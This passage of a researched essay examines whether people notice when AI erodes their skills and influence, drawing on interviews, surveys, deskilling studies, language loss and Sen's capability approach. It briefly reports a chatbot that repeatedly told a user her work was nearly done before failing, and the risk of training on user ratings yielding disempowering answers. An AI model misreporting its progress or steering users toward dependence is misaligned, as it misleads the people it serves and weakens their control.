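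If developers trained Claude directly on such ratings, it might learn to give more disempowering answers. In practice, they often use a preference model, a separate AI model that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, with Claude writing 32 answers to each. Picking the highest-scoring answers had little effect on how common disempowering ones were, so the scores didn't reflect users' apparent liking for these answers, but using them didn't protect users either.

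### Feeling capable and feeling powerless

Finding out what people think of their AI use as a whole requires asking them. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025, mostly for about two hours at home or at work.

People most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. Rhonda, who runs a small business, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because it had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. She thought AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%.

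Many participants also worried about what they were losing. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, had caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". Others were afraid of becoming dependent. They had noticed a possible loss but did not plan to use AI any less.

People who felt more capable rarely felt that they had influence over society. Elsa, an actor and writer in Berlin, felt powerless over what AI would do to society: "I can't stop it." Relative disempowerment might feel roughly like this, but the feeling isn't evidence that Elsa has lost influence, since few actors had much control over the course of technology before chatbots.

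The people who reported the largest gains tended to have the least stable lives. Angela, who had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, called her chatbot her "big sister". Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends, used his mainly for administration and lesson planning and thought of it as a tool. The chatbot may well have helped Angela, but she was comparing it with very little support, so her enthusiasm is weaker evidence of whether it is a good substitute for a sister.

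Google funded the study, and several of the researchers work there. The participants were unusually keen users, and the study recorded their perceived gains, which might differ from their actual gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, which means accepting a system's output without checking it enough. Some people could therefore feel more capable while their abilities decline.

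### How much control people want

Wider surveys find that more people are using AI, but without much enthusiasm. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, while 40% expected AI to harm society and 16% expected it to do good. People were less pessimistic about its effect on their own lives, with 31% expecting harm and 23% a benefit. Pew's Jeffrey Gottfried, quoted in The Next Web (2026), said people were using AI but remained "highly skeptical" of it.

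Younger adults, who have more of their working lives at stake, were warier than older ones. It is too early to see the reverse, which we might expect from a shifting baseline once the young take AI for granted. Even an 18-year-old in this survey was 14 when ChatGPT came out. The useful comparison will be with adults who can't remember a time before chatbots.

In Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*, a majority of Americans also said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. So people do perceive a lack of control, and perhaps a loss of it. However, the question is about exposure to AI rather than influence over society. Someone who could switch off every AI system in her home would have full control in this sense, but could still have no say in how her town used AI.

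People can also feel in control without having control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) mentions Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps decide how their engines deploy power at critical moments. These drivers know the older cars. A driver who had only raced the new ones might feel fully in charge, as the young councillor does when she picks from three prepared options.

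When asked, people do set limits on what AI may do for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in the US and UK chose among three AI advisors for various imagined tasks. They rejected all three in 12% of choices when the advisor would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. In the other 62% of choices about acting, they would still have let one of the advisors act.

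When choosing whom to ask about a personal dilemma, participants most often (40% of the time) picked the advisor that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. This is some reassurance that people want more than flattery. It might also mean that an AI system could lead people away from what they would otherwise choose, as long as it used reasons they liked. But Park and colleagues inferred participants' values from a short questionnaire, so some participants may simply have agreed with the recommendation.

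### When dependence feels like a preference

Travis worries about losing his mental agility. A later Travis might have lost it, no longer worry and insist that he never needed it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, call this preference inversion. On their definition, three things must be true together:

- the person prefers to go on delegating a task;
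- she can no longer do it unaided to a set standard;
- she discounts or denies the loss.

Someone who can still do the task, or who accurately recognises what she has given up, is delegating rationally. The doctor in the town therefore does not show preference inversion. The young councillor, who never had a skill to lose, does not show it either, so the idea applies mainly to people who live through a change rather than to those born after it.

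If the word "discounts" covers people who know exactly what they have lost and think it matters little, a researcher can treat a disagreement about values as a symptom. Denial is safer to use because researchers can compare what a person believes about her abilities with what she can do.

Preference inversion is a hypothesis, and Margondai and colleagues present their whole model as theory. They propose a long-term study comparing people who work with and without AI, with regular tests of unaided performance. The study is meant to show whether skill declines steadily or holds up for a while and then drops sharply, but it would not show whether people recognise the decline.

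A direct test would need to take people who can still do the task and split them into three groups. One would work without AI, another would use it for everything, and a third would use it but work unaided one day a week. Every six months, people would predict how well they could do the task alone, take a test, and say whether they wanted to keep the AI system.

If the hypothesis is right, people who use AI for everything will lose skill, keep predicting good scores for themselves, and become keener to keep the system than AI users who have stayed in practice. If both groups like the system equally well, lost skill isn't what makes people prefer it. If those who have lost skill accurately predict their low scores, they know what they have given up. Researchers could then retrain them and ask again whether they want to keep the system.

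### Objection alongside adoption

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that disempowerment could proceed quietly. He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out people who notice what is happening and organise against it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage its training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on its use. Jedlička adds that the workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Warnings of disempowerment could also prevent it if enough people act on them.

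He also points out that people act on what they believe is happening. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Similarly, workers might organise against AI after layoffs it didn't cause. This is a good reply to the argument that nobody will resist a loss they can't perceive, because they may resist for some other reason. But their demands would probably concern jobs or surveillance, so a union could win excellent protection for its members while an AI system went on deciding which options reached the council.

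The surveys support Jedlička's view that the public isn't quietly content. They also show that people can readily object to AI and still adopt it. Anyone who gives up a useful chatbot loses its help but makes almost no difference to society, so even a population of sceptics might keep using AI unless they could act together.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also accepts that some people may come to see AI companions as normal, and that those whose livelihoods depend on AI may defend it. His objection is strong against the idea that nobody will notice at any stage, but weaker if people notice early, fail to stop the change and then get used to it.

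He also thinks gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. For that to happen, people would still have to feel that something was missing, or some new harm would have to provoke them.

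## Skills lost to earlier technologies and whether anyone missed them

People have handed skills over to tools many times, and some of these cases are old enough that we can tell whether anyone regretted it. Some losses seem to have done little harm, but in other cases institutions decided they had made a mistake and tried to bring the skill back.

### Writing and memory

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about an Egyptian god who offers King Thamus writing as an aid to memory. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and become forgetful, and that they will seem wise when they are not.

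Thamus, the king in Plato's *Phaedrus* who warned that writing would make people forgetful, was partly right. In the 1930s Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia who composed epic poems as they performed. One of them, Avdo Međedović, could not read and dictated a poem of more than 12,000 lines. Lord thought that singers who came to rely on fixed, written versions of songs lost the ability to compose while performing.

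Few readers today regret this. Hardly anyone needs to perform an epic, and writing has preserved far more than memory could. People can still train their memories. Some Muslims learn the whole Quran by heart, and Martin Dresler and colleagues (2017) found that six weeks of practice with an ancient memory technique more than doubled the number of words people could recall from a list of 72. But most readers have never had a trained memory, so they can't easily judge what they are missing.

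### Finding the way

Inuit hunters traditionally navigate by signs such as the wind, the shapes of snowdrifts and the stars. Claudio Aporta and Eric Higgs (2005) described how hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, took up GPS. GPS helped even experienced hunters, especially in fog, but older people worried that the young would rely on it without learning to read the land and ice. The direct route on a GPS screen may cross thin ice, and a hunter who depends on the device could die if it fails.

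The elders noticed the danger early because they still had the skill. Aporta recorded some of this knowledge by travelling with hunters and using GPS to map trails they knew from memory, but these maps don't teach anyone to read a snowdrift. Aporta and Higgs thought that people lose both safety and the "sense of fulfillment and accomplishment" that comes from engaging fully with a place.

In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy began to phase out teaching celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) because GPS was easier and far more accurate. The Navy came to regret the loss before any disaster had exposed it, and the academy brought the subject back in 2015, largely because an enemy might jam GPS or attack the computers that depend on it. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so there were still plenty of people who knew how to do it.

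For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Those who had used GPS for more hours in their lives tended to draw slightly worse maps of a maze (a correlation of −0.22) and notice fewer landmarks (−0.26). These correlations account for only about 5% to 7% of the differences between people on these measures.

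Three years later the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in map drawing (correlation −0.52, 95% interval −0.79 to −0.21). This effect is larger, but it comes from very few people, and only 16 of the 55 correlations reported across the two stages were statistically significant. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions.

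The researchers suggest that GPS caused the decline, because heavy users did not report a worsening sense of direction that might have led them to use it. But the interval for that comparison runs from −0.92 to 0.98, so it is compatible with almost anything. People's ratings of their own sense of direction were also a poor guide to their performance. The ratings were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but made more mistakes once the researchers rearranged the paths. People can therefore be bad navigators without knowing it, which weakens the argument about cause and makes it more plausible that someone could lose the skill without noticing.

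### Flying by hand

Airline pilots use the autopilot for most of a flight. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away various kinds of automation. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, although they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) found more decline in manual skills. Among 126 pilots, those with less recent practice flew a manual approach less precisely.

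Crashes drew public attention to the decline in pilots' manual flying skills. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew then stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators cited the crew's lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as one of several factors. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

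### Doctors who work with AI

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional skill comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced a system that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

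Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A doctor would have struggled to notice this. The 648 examinations come to about 34 per doctor, so a fall of six percentage points means each doctor missed adenomas in about two more patients over three months. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was more than they found without it at the time but no more than they had found before the clinics bought it.

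Other explanations are possible. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled in the second period, mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the clinics took more patients off their waiting lists. The clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, possibly in part because those rates were high by chance. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two colleagues described the work as hypothesis-generating.

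Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first. Neither group's skill had changed significantly by the end.

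This doesn't refute the Polish finding, because Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps rather than adenomas and tested the doctors when they no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Perhaps people become less vigilant while they have help and recover once they have to manage alone.

Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those of the 53 doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving even without AI, while the rest showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes the result but points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

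*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. AI may well erode this skill in some conditions, but we don't yet know how often, how badly or for how long.

Some doctors may never learn to do a task that AI does for them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls this "never-skilling", as distinct from deskilling, which is losing a skill one already has. Never-skilling describes the young councillor in the invented town better than deskilling does. Using AI early in training doesn't always have this effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better results from doctors who had trained with AI, though they studied only six doctors.

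### Which lost skills matter

*Who's in Charge?* argues that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on her values. On this view, someone who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

This seems right for a weekend sailor within sight of the coast, but less clearly right for a warship. An enemy can feed a GPS receiver false signals, and a navigator with no other way to check will then believe that her ship is somewhere it isn't. She has lost a skill she needed to see the world accurately, so the loss matters by Sharma and colleagues' test. The test still works, but its answer depends on whether something else, such as radar, a coastline or a colleague with a sextant, could reveal an error in the tool.

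Supervising a machine therefore takes some skill, though not always the skill the machine replaced. Suppose an AI system makes 20 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, and its supervisor catches 80% of them. She corrects 16 and misses 4. If her skill fades until she catches only 30%, she corrects 6 and misses 14, which more than triples the harm. But because fewer corrections are logged, the system appears to have improved unless someone checks its decisions independently.

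van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, defend some loss of skill on these grounds. If AI reliably spots polyps, doctors can spend more attention on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how doctors perform with it and without it.

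Judgment is harder to give up safely than other skills, because people need it to decide which skills they can do without. Margondai and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that people have worried about every new tool since writing. Writing took over memory and calculators took over arithmetic, but people still had to work out what to do with the result. AI can also take over the analysis and the decision. They add that companies often design AI products to keep people using them, and that a personalised system learns about its user while the user practises less.

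Evidence that AI weakens judgment itself is thin. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of their own writing and still did worse when they later wrote without it. They acknowledge that several of the findings they rely on are correlational or not peer reviewed. The 747 pilots may be a better warning, because their thinking had declined more than their hand-flying.

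The loss of judgment also raises a problem for Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, which depends on what happens to a person rather than what she is able to do. By their definition, a mother who can no longer assess schools is not disempowered if her AI system always picks the school she would have chosen. But if the system began to choose badly, she would be unable to tell and would probably be just as satisfied.

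### What made people regret a loss

| Skill | What drew attention to the loss | Who still had the skill | Remaining use | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing and reciting from memory | Little after the first warnings | Reciters and hobbyists | Small for most people | Little regret |
| Inuit wayfinding | Dangerous routes and unreliable devices | Elders and experienced hunters | Survival | Concern among elders and efforts to record what they know |
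| Celestial navigation | The threat of attacks on GPS | Merchant navy instructors | A backup in wartime | The academy restored the course |
| Manual flying | Crashes and simulator tests | Most pilots, to varying degrees | Emergencies | Regulators encouraged more practice |
| Finding adenomas unaided | A comparison of clinic records | The same doctors, to a lesser degree | Checking the AI or working without it | Too early to say |

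Whether people missed a lost skill seems to have depended mostly on whether it still had a use. Thamus gave a clear warning about memory, and some people still have the skill, but most get by without it and don't regret it. When the newer technology failed, it became obvious that an old skill could still be useful. The Navy acted without such a failure, but it had a strong reason to imagine one because planning for an enemy's attack is part of its work.

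Surviving practitioners could teach the skill and see what others lacked. Most of the regret in these five cases came from them or from institutions responsible for safety, rather than from people who had never had the skill. The cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a fair sample.

### Skills that left no trace

We know about these five losses because somebody recorded them or still had the skill. If a skill disappeared before anyone described it, nobody is left who could say whether they miss it. So we can't conclude from these cases that people usually notice important losses. People are also more likely to record and preserve the skills they value, so regret may be more common among known losses than among all losses.

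Archaeologists occasionally find a loss that the people affected may not have known about. Bones in ancient rubbish heaps show that Aboriginal people in Tasmania ate scale fish until roughly 4,000 years ago and then apparently stopped. When James Cook's crew offered Tasmanians fish in 1777, they refused it with disgust. The archaeologist Rhys Jones saw the end of fishing as a damaging loss of knowledge in an isolated population. Others think people had better food to gather, such as seals and shellfish. People might feel disgust at fish whether their ancestors had given up fishing wisely or had forgotten how, so the reaction doesn't settle the question.

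### How far these cases apply to AI

In each of the modern cases, people lost one skill but kept control of the institutions that could restore it, and kept the ability to decide whether to do so. The Naval Academy needed only to change its timetable. Airlines can schedule more manual flying, and hospitals can switch the AI off on some days.

Relearning also takes time. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it, but a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected has no time to retrain. An institution may have more time, but it still needs to find someone who can teach the skill.

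Gradual disempowerment could remove many skills at once, including those people use to run navies, regulators and hospitals. An admiral who worried about GPS could bring back sextant training. But if admirals had come to rely on an AI system's advice about which skills sailors needed, they would bring it back only if the system recommended it.

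## Languages and cultures lost, and what descendants say

The US Naval Academy could resume teaching celestial navigation by changing its timetable. A lost language is harder to bring back, because people need others to speak it with. Thousands of communities have given up a language, and in some of them descendants have said what they think of the loss.

### How a language disappears in three generations

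Language shift is linguists' term for a community giving up one language and taking up another. In *Say No More*, an article about the Kawesqar, an Indigenous people of southern Chile, Hitt (2004) describes its usual course. The grandmother is fluent. Her son may understand her, but he grew up speaking Spanish. The grandchildren speak only Spanish and giggle at the way she talks. Hitt writes that even a language with hundreds of thousands of speakers can collapse in two generations, "sometimes without anyone noticing".

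Parents in the middle generation often choose not to pass on the old language. Teachers may have punished them for speaking it, or employers may have turned them away, and they want their children to have an easier time. The parents have some idea of what their children will lose, but the children don't, which makes language shift a clear case of generational amnesia.

Grandchildren can miss talking to their grandparents even though they can't miss speaking a language they never spoke. MPR News' *The heartache and grief of losing your parents' language* (2021) features Laura Yuen, a newspaper columnist who can't speak her immigrant parents' Mandarin or Cantonese. Neither language is endangered, so what she has lost is a connection to her family. This kind of grief probably fades with time, because once the last fluent grandparents have died, children share a language with all their remaining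 relatives.

Descendants may not know which language they lost. The journalist Sophia Smith Galer had always told people that her mother and grandmother spoke Italian, and felt she had missed her chance to learn it. In an extract in PLAI's *Global Languages on the Brink*, she describes finding out that the words they used at home came from a different language, emigliän.

Sensible decisions by individual families can also end a language that many of them wanted to keep. Suppose a village has 100 families. Passing on the language takes each family 10 units of effort and brings it 0.2 units of benefit for every other family that does the same. If they all do it, each has a net gain of 99 × 0.2 − 10 = 9.8. If a new factory leads 60 families to stop, each of the remaining 40 gets a benefit of only 39 × 0.2 = 7.8. That is less than the effort, so they have a reason to stop too, even though nobody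 forces them to and they would have continued if their neighbours had.

### How many languages are at risk

People speak about 7,000 languages, and *What is the future of the world's linguistic diversity?* reports that around half are endangered. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) examined 6,511 spoken languages and 51 factors that might explain which are in danger. They estimate that without intervention the rate of loss could triple within 40 years, and that more than 1,500 languages could disappear by 2100. In Australia, people still speak 40 Indigenous languages, but children are learning only 12 of them, according to Scimex's *1,500 endangered languages at high risk*.

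Earlier forecasts were more pessimistic. In 1992 the linguist Michael Krauss estimated that the world had 6,000 languages and suggested that 3,000 of them would die out during the 21st century. He relied partly on his own guesses and those of two colleagues, because few governments kept good figures.

Bromham and colleagues found that languages tend to be more endangered where there are more roads and where people spend more years in school. These are correlations, but they fit the reasons parents give, since roads and schools give children opportunities, usually in a bigger language.

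### Whether anyone should object

Krauss's forecast appeared in *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992), a set of essays urging linguists to help threatened communities. Ken Hale, who organised the essays, accepted that languages had always died out. But he argued that modern losses were different, because politically dominant cultures were overwhelming local ones and destroying intellectual diversity along with the languages. Krauss listed causes ranging from genocide and forced assimilation to television, which he called "cultural nerve gas".

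The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied in the same journal with *Another view of endangered languages* (Ladefoged, 1992). He pointed out that Tanzania was trying to unite its people through Swahili and saw tribalism as a threat. He thought it would be irresponsible for a visiting linguist to work against that effort. He also told of a man in Kenya who spoke Dahalo, a language with very few speakers, and whose sons spoke only Swahili. The man smiled as he said this, and was proud that his sons had been to school. Ladefoged did not feel entitled to say the man was wrong.

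Mufwene defends this view in *Language Endangerment*, complaining that linguists count what people lose when they change languages but seldom what they gain. Dutch, German and Swedish settlers in the United States also gave up their languages, because English offered them better opportunities. In most of sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Africa's Endangered Languages* (2017), the most immediate threat to a minority language is another local language, not a coloniser's. Some of what disappears may also deserve to disappear. *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nikhil Krishnan, who mentions forms of address that perpetuate caste distinctions.

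Nancy Dorian replied to Ladefoged in 1993. She had worked for decades with Gaelic speakers in the fishing villages of East Sutherland, Scotland, and had surprised Celtic scholars by finding more than 200 of them there, according to gaelic.co's *Nancy Dorian's "Greatest Hits"*. She argued that parents often abandon a language because others have long despised its speakers, so their choice is less free than it looks. She also pointed out that later generations, who are more secure, often regret the choice and may blame their elders for it. The Dahalo speaker's grandchildren may therefore not share his view.

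Dorian seems right that a father's contentment is weak evidence of what his grandchildren will think. But a grandchild's regret doesn't prove that he chose badly. She may be imagining her present life with the old language added, while her grandfather thought he had to choose between the language and her schooling. Davis reports that the linguist David Crystal thinks minority children should learn both languages. Where they could have done so, the regret is a fairer criticism of the choice.

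### Descendants who wanted a language back

Some descendants have put years of work into reviving a language. Four well-known cases started from very different positions.

| Language | How far it had declined | What people had to work with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | No native speakers for well over a thousand years | Scripture, prayer and a continuous written tradition | At least five million native speakers |
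| Māori (New Zealand) | Fewer than 5% of Māori schoolchildren could speak it by 1975 | Tens of thousands of mostly older speakers | About 214,000 people could hold a conversation in it in 2023 |
| Wampanoag (Massachusetts) | No speakers for about 150 years | A Bible printed in 1663, and deeds and letters by Wampanoag writers | A child born in 2004 became the first native speaker in generations |
| Myaamia (US Midwest) | The last native speakers died in the 1960s | Missionaries' dictionaries and linguists' notes | One couple raised four children with it, and the tribe now teaches it |

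People can revive a language with no native speakers, as they did with Hebrew, but the circumstances of that revival were unusual. Jewish immigrants to Palestine came from many countries and needed a common language, and educated men could already read Hebrew. Its success also hastened the decline of Yiddish and other languages the immigrants had brought.

Māori shows how hard it is to sustain a language revival. Māori families opened the first language nests, preschools run entirely in Māori, in 1982, and by the mid-1990s about 14,000 children attended them. Yet the share of Māori people who could hold a conversation in the language fell from about 25% in 2001 to 21% in 2013. Others have still adopted the model. A school in New South Wales that teaches in Gumbaynggirr, an Aboriginal language, opened with 15 pupils in 2022 and later had 95 enrolled for the following year, according to a news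 report on the blog Language Hat.

A revived language also differs from the one people lost. The linguist Suzanne Romaine, whom Davis quotes, found that pupils who learn a language at school often simplify or drop its most complex parts. Their own children will take the simpler version as normal.

People can value a lost language without wanting to speak it every day. In Ireland's 2022 census, about 1.9 million people, or 40% of those asked, said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 spoke it daily outside school. More people will therefore say they regret the loss of a language than will agree to use it in daily life.

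### Descendants who don't seem to mind

Many communities have changed languages without any notable attempt to change back. Mufwene points out that people spoke Celtic languages across much of what is now France and Spain before Latin spread. Hardly anyone in France today mourns Gaulish. Descendants of Dutch settlers in New York have not tried to restore Dutch there, although Dutch, unlike Gaulish, is still spoken in Europe and they can learn it if they want to.

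We can't tell how common regret is by counting revivals, because people who regret a loss form groups and give interviews, while people who are content do nothing noticeable. Suppose 200 communities have lost their languages and revival movements form in ten. A researcher who interviews the members of all ten movements will find almost universal regret, whatever everyone else thinks. Journalists also look for the most moving cases. Undark's *The Last Word* (2016) describes an analysis of news coverage by the communications scholar Nancy Rivenburgh, who found that nearly 40% of the articles began with a personal story about last speakers.

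But the lack of a movement doesn't prove that descendants are content. Some don't know that their ancestors spoke another language, as Smith Galer didn't. Others may want the language back but have no teacher, no records or no time. To survey descendants fairly, researchers would choose them at random, in places with and without a movement, and ask what they knew about the language before asking whether they missed it. The researchers would then tell them the language's history and ask again. Without such surveys, the evidence shows that regret can return after several generations, but not how often it does.

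### Harm that descendants may not connect with the loss

Losing a language might also harm people who never think about the loss. Darcy Hallett, Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde (2007) compared youth suicide rates in First Nations communities in British Columbia. The rate was about 13 per 100,000 a year in communities where at least half the members said they could hold a conversation in their own language, and about 97 in the rest. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for six other signs of cultural continuity, such as self-government and community control of schools and health services.

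The gap is striking, but the first group had only a few small communities. One death among 1,280 young people over six years gives a rate of 13 per 100,000 a year, and a second death would double it.

The study also doesn't isolate language as the cause. Hallett and colleagues compared communities, not individuals, so we don't know whether the young people who died spoke the language. Communities that kept their languages may have been more remote, suffered less from residential schools or held on to more of their land, any of which could also have protected young people. A community in crisis may also stop passing on its language. Davis raises the same doubt about similar research, since people who are already doing well may be keener to study their ancestral language. Aeon's *Language is at the heart of indigenous community health* describes a similar link in Utopia, an Aboriginal community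 in Australia where 88% of people speak Alyawarr, but the same doubts apply.

If the link is even partly causal, asking descendants whether they regret the loss would miss some of the damage. A teenager in despair might not know that the loss of her great-grandparents' language had anything to do with it.

### When the loss becomes hard to state

The philosopher Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) examines a deeper loss through the life of Plenty Coups, a Crow chief who lived through his people's move to a reservation in Montana in the 1880s. When he told his story to a white writer late in life, he said of the buffalo's disappearance, "After this nothing happened", and would say little about the years that followed.

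Plenty Coups did a great deal in those years, including farming and travelling to Washington to defend Crow land. Lear suggests he may have meant something other than sadness. The Crow had judged a man's life largely by his courage in war. A warrior could win honour by striking an armed enemy with a decorated stick, or plant the stick in the ground during a battle to show that he would not retreat past it. Once the US government ended war between tribes, no Crow could succeed or fail at this. Someone could still push the stick into the ground, but it would no longer count as the same act.

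On Lear's reading, the Crow lost the concepts they needed to say how their lives were going. A young Crow born on the reservation could learn that her grandfather had planted such a stick, but she could not wish to do it herself in any practical sense. Lear says he is exploring what Plenty Coups might have meant, and an old man's grief would also explain the remark.

Something similar could happen in the invented town. The retired councillor might complain that the council no longer sets the budget. The young councillor would answer that it sets one every spring, and she would be right in the only sense of "set" she knows.

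The title of Lear's *Radical Hope* refers to Plenty Coups's response. Plenty Coups hoped that the Crow would find a good way to live, though he could not yet say what it would be, and he urged the young to get an education. If the Crow did find such a way, their descendants might be right not to regret every loss. Losing concepts therefore makes contentment harder to interpret, but does not prove it mistaken.

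### The comparison with Indigenous cultures today

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped artists produce more elaborate traditional work, spread cultural knowledge and strengthen ties between tribes, but these cultures have little influence within modern states. Human culture as a whole might end up in a similar position.

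The comparison is useful for showing that we can infer very little about a people's power from the quantity and quality of their art. A nation can have superb carvers but no say over a pipeline. The comparison is weaker as an example of people living well, because many Indigenous communities are poor and some have very high suicide rates. It also differs from the AI case because Indigenous artists still make Indigenous art, whereas AI systems might make most of what people read and hear.

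The histories also differ in whether the loss was forced. In Hill (2022), *Tadodaho on language*, Sid Hill, the Tadodaho, or spiritual leader, of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, describes colonisers who "severed our tongues" and then punished people for being unable to speak. Forced loss leaves descendants with a grievance and someone to hold responsible, so part of what they want back is justice. People who give up influence to AI because it is convenient will be more like the Dutch settlers in New York, and their descendants may regret the loss less than the revival movements suggest.

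The Wampanoag had to reconstruct their language from an old Bible and legal papers. A society that handed its decisions to AI would probably leave an enormous archive, so missing records should be a smaller problem for its descendants. But they might rely on AI systems to find and explain what the archive contained.

These peoples could get help from outside, which is the biggest difference between their losses and gradual disempowerment by AI. Jessie Little Doe Baird, who led the revival of the Wampanoag language, studied linguistics with Ken Hale at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Crow had stopped holding their Sun Dance, a religious ceremony, by about 1875, and learned one again in 1941 from the Shoshone, who had kept theirs. Māori campaigners won legal recognition for their language from a parliament that could still pass its own laws. If people everywhere had handed over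 the same abilities to AI, no other group would be able to teach them again, and campaigners would have no parliament that could still make laws for itself.

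## Judging loss by what people are able to do

A Māori parent today can send her child to a preschool run in Māori, which her grandparents could not do when they were raising children. She has this option even if she chooses an English-speaking preschool and never thinks about the Māori one. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the term "capability" for this kind of option, a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not the person uses or wants it. If we judge people's lives by their capabilities, we can say they have lost something without showing that they miss it.

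### Why Sen looked past contentment

Sen thought that happiness and satisfied desires were poor measures of deprived people's well-being. In a passage from 1985, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he describes landless labourers, overworked servants and subdued housewives who "come to terms with their respective predicaments". They stop wanting what they can't expect to get. Elster defined adaptive preferences by how people form them, but Sen was more worried that such preferences can hide deprivation. A government that measured only satisfaction would see little reason to help these people.

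An outsider can often check how the people Sen had in mind are actually doing. For example, a doctor can find that a man is seriously ill even though he says his health is fine. To assess people's influence in the same way, we first have to say what they should be able to do.

Sen distinguishes capabilities from functionings, which are the things a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may have the same functioning, in that they are equally hungry, but their capabilities differ because the person fasting could choose to eat.

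Owning the means to do something isn't enough either. A person without legs might be delighted with a bicycle, but she still can't use it to get around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for whatever determines how much someone can get out of a resource, such as her health, local customs and the state of the roads. In the invented town, the council's legal power over the budget is a resource, but the council can't use it to produce a budget without people who know how to draft one.

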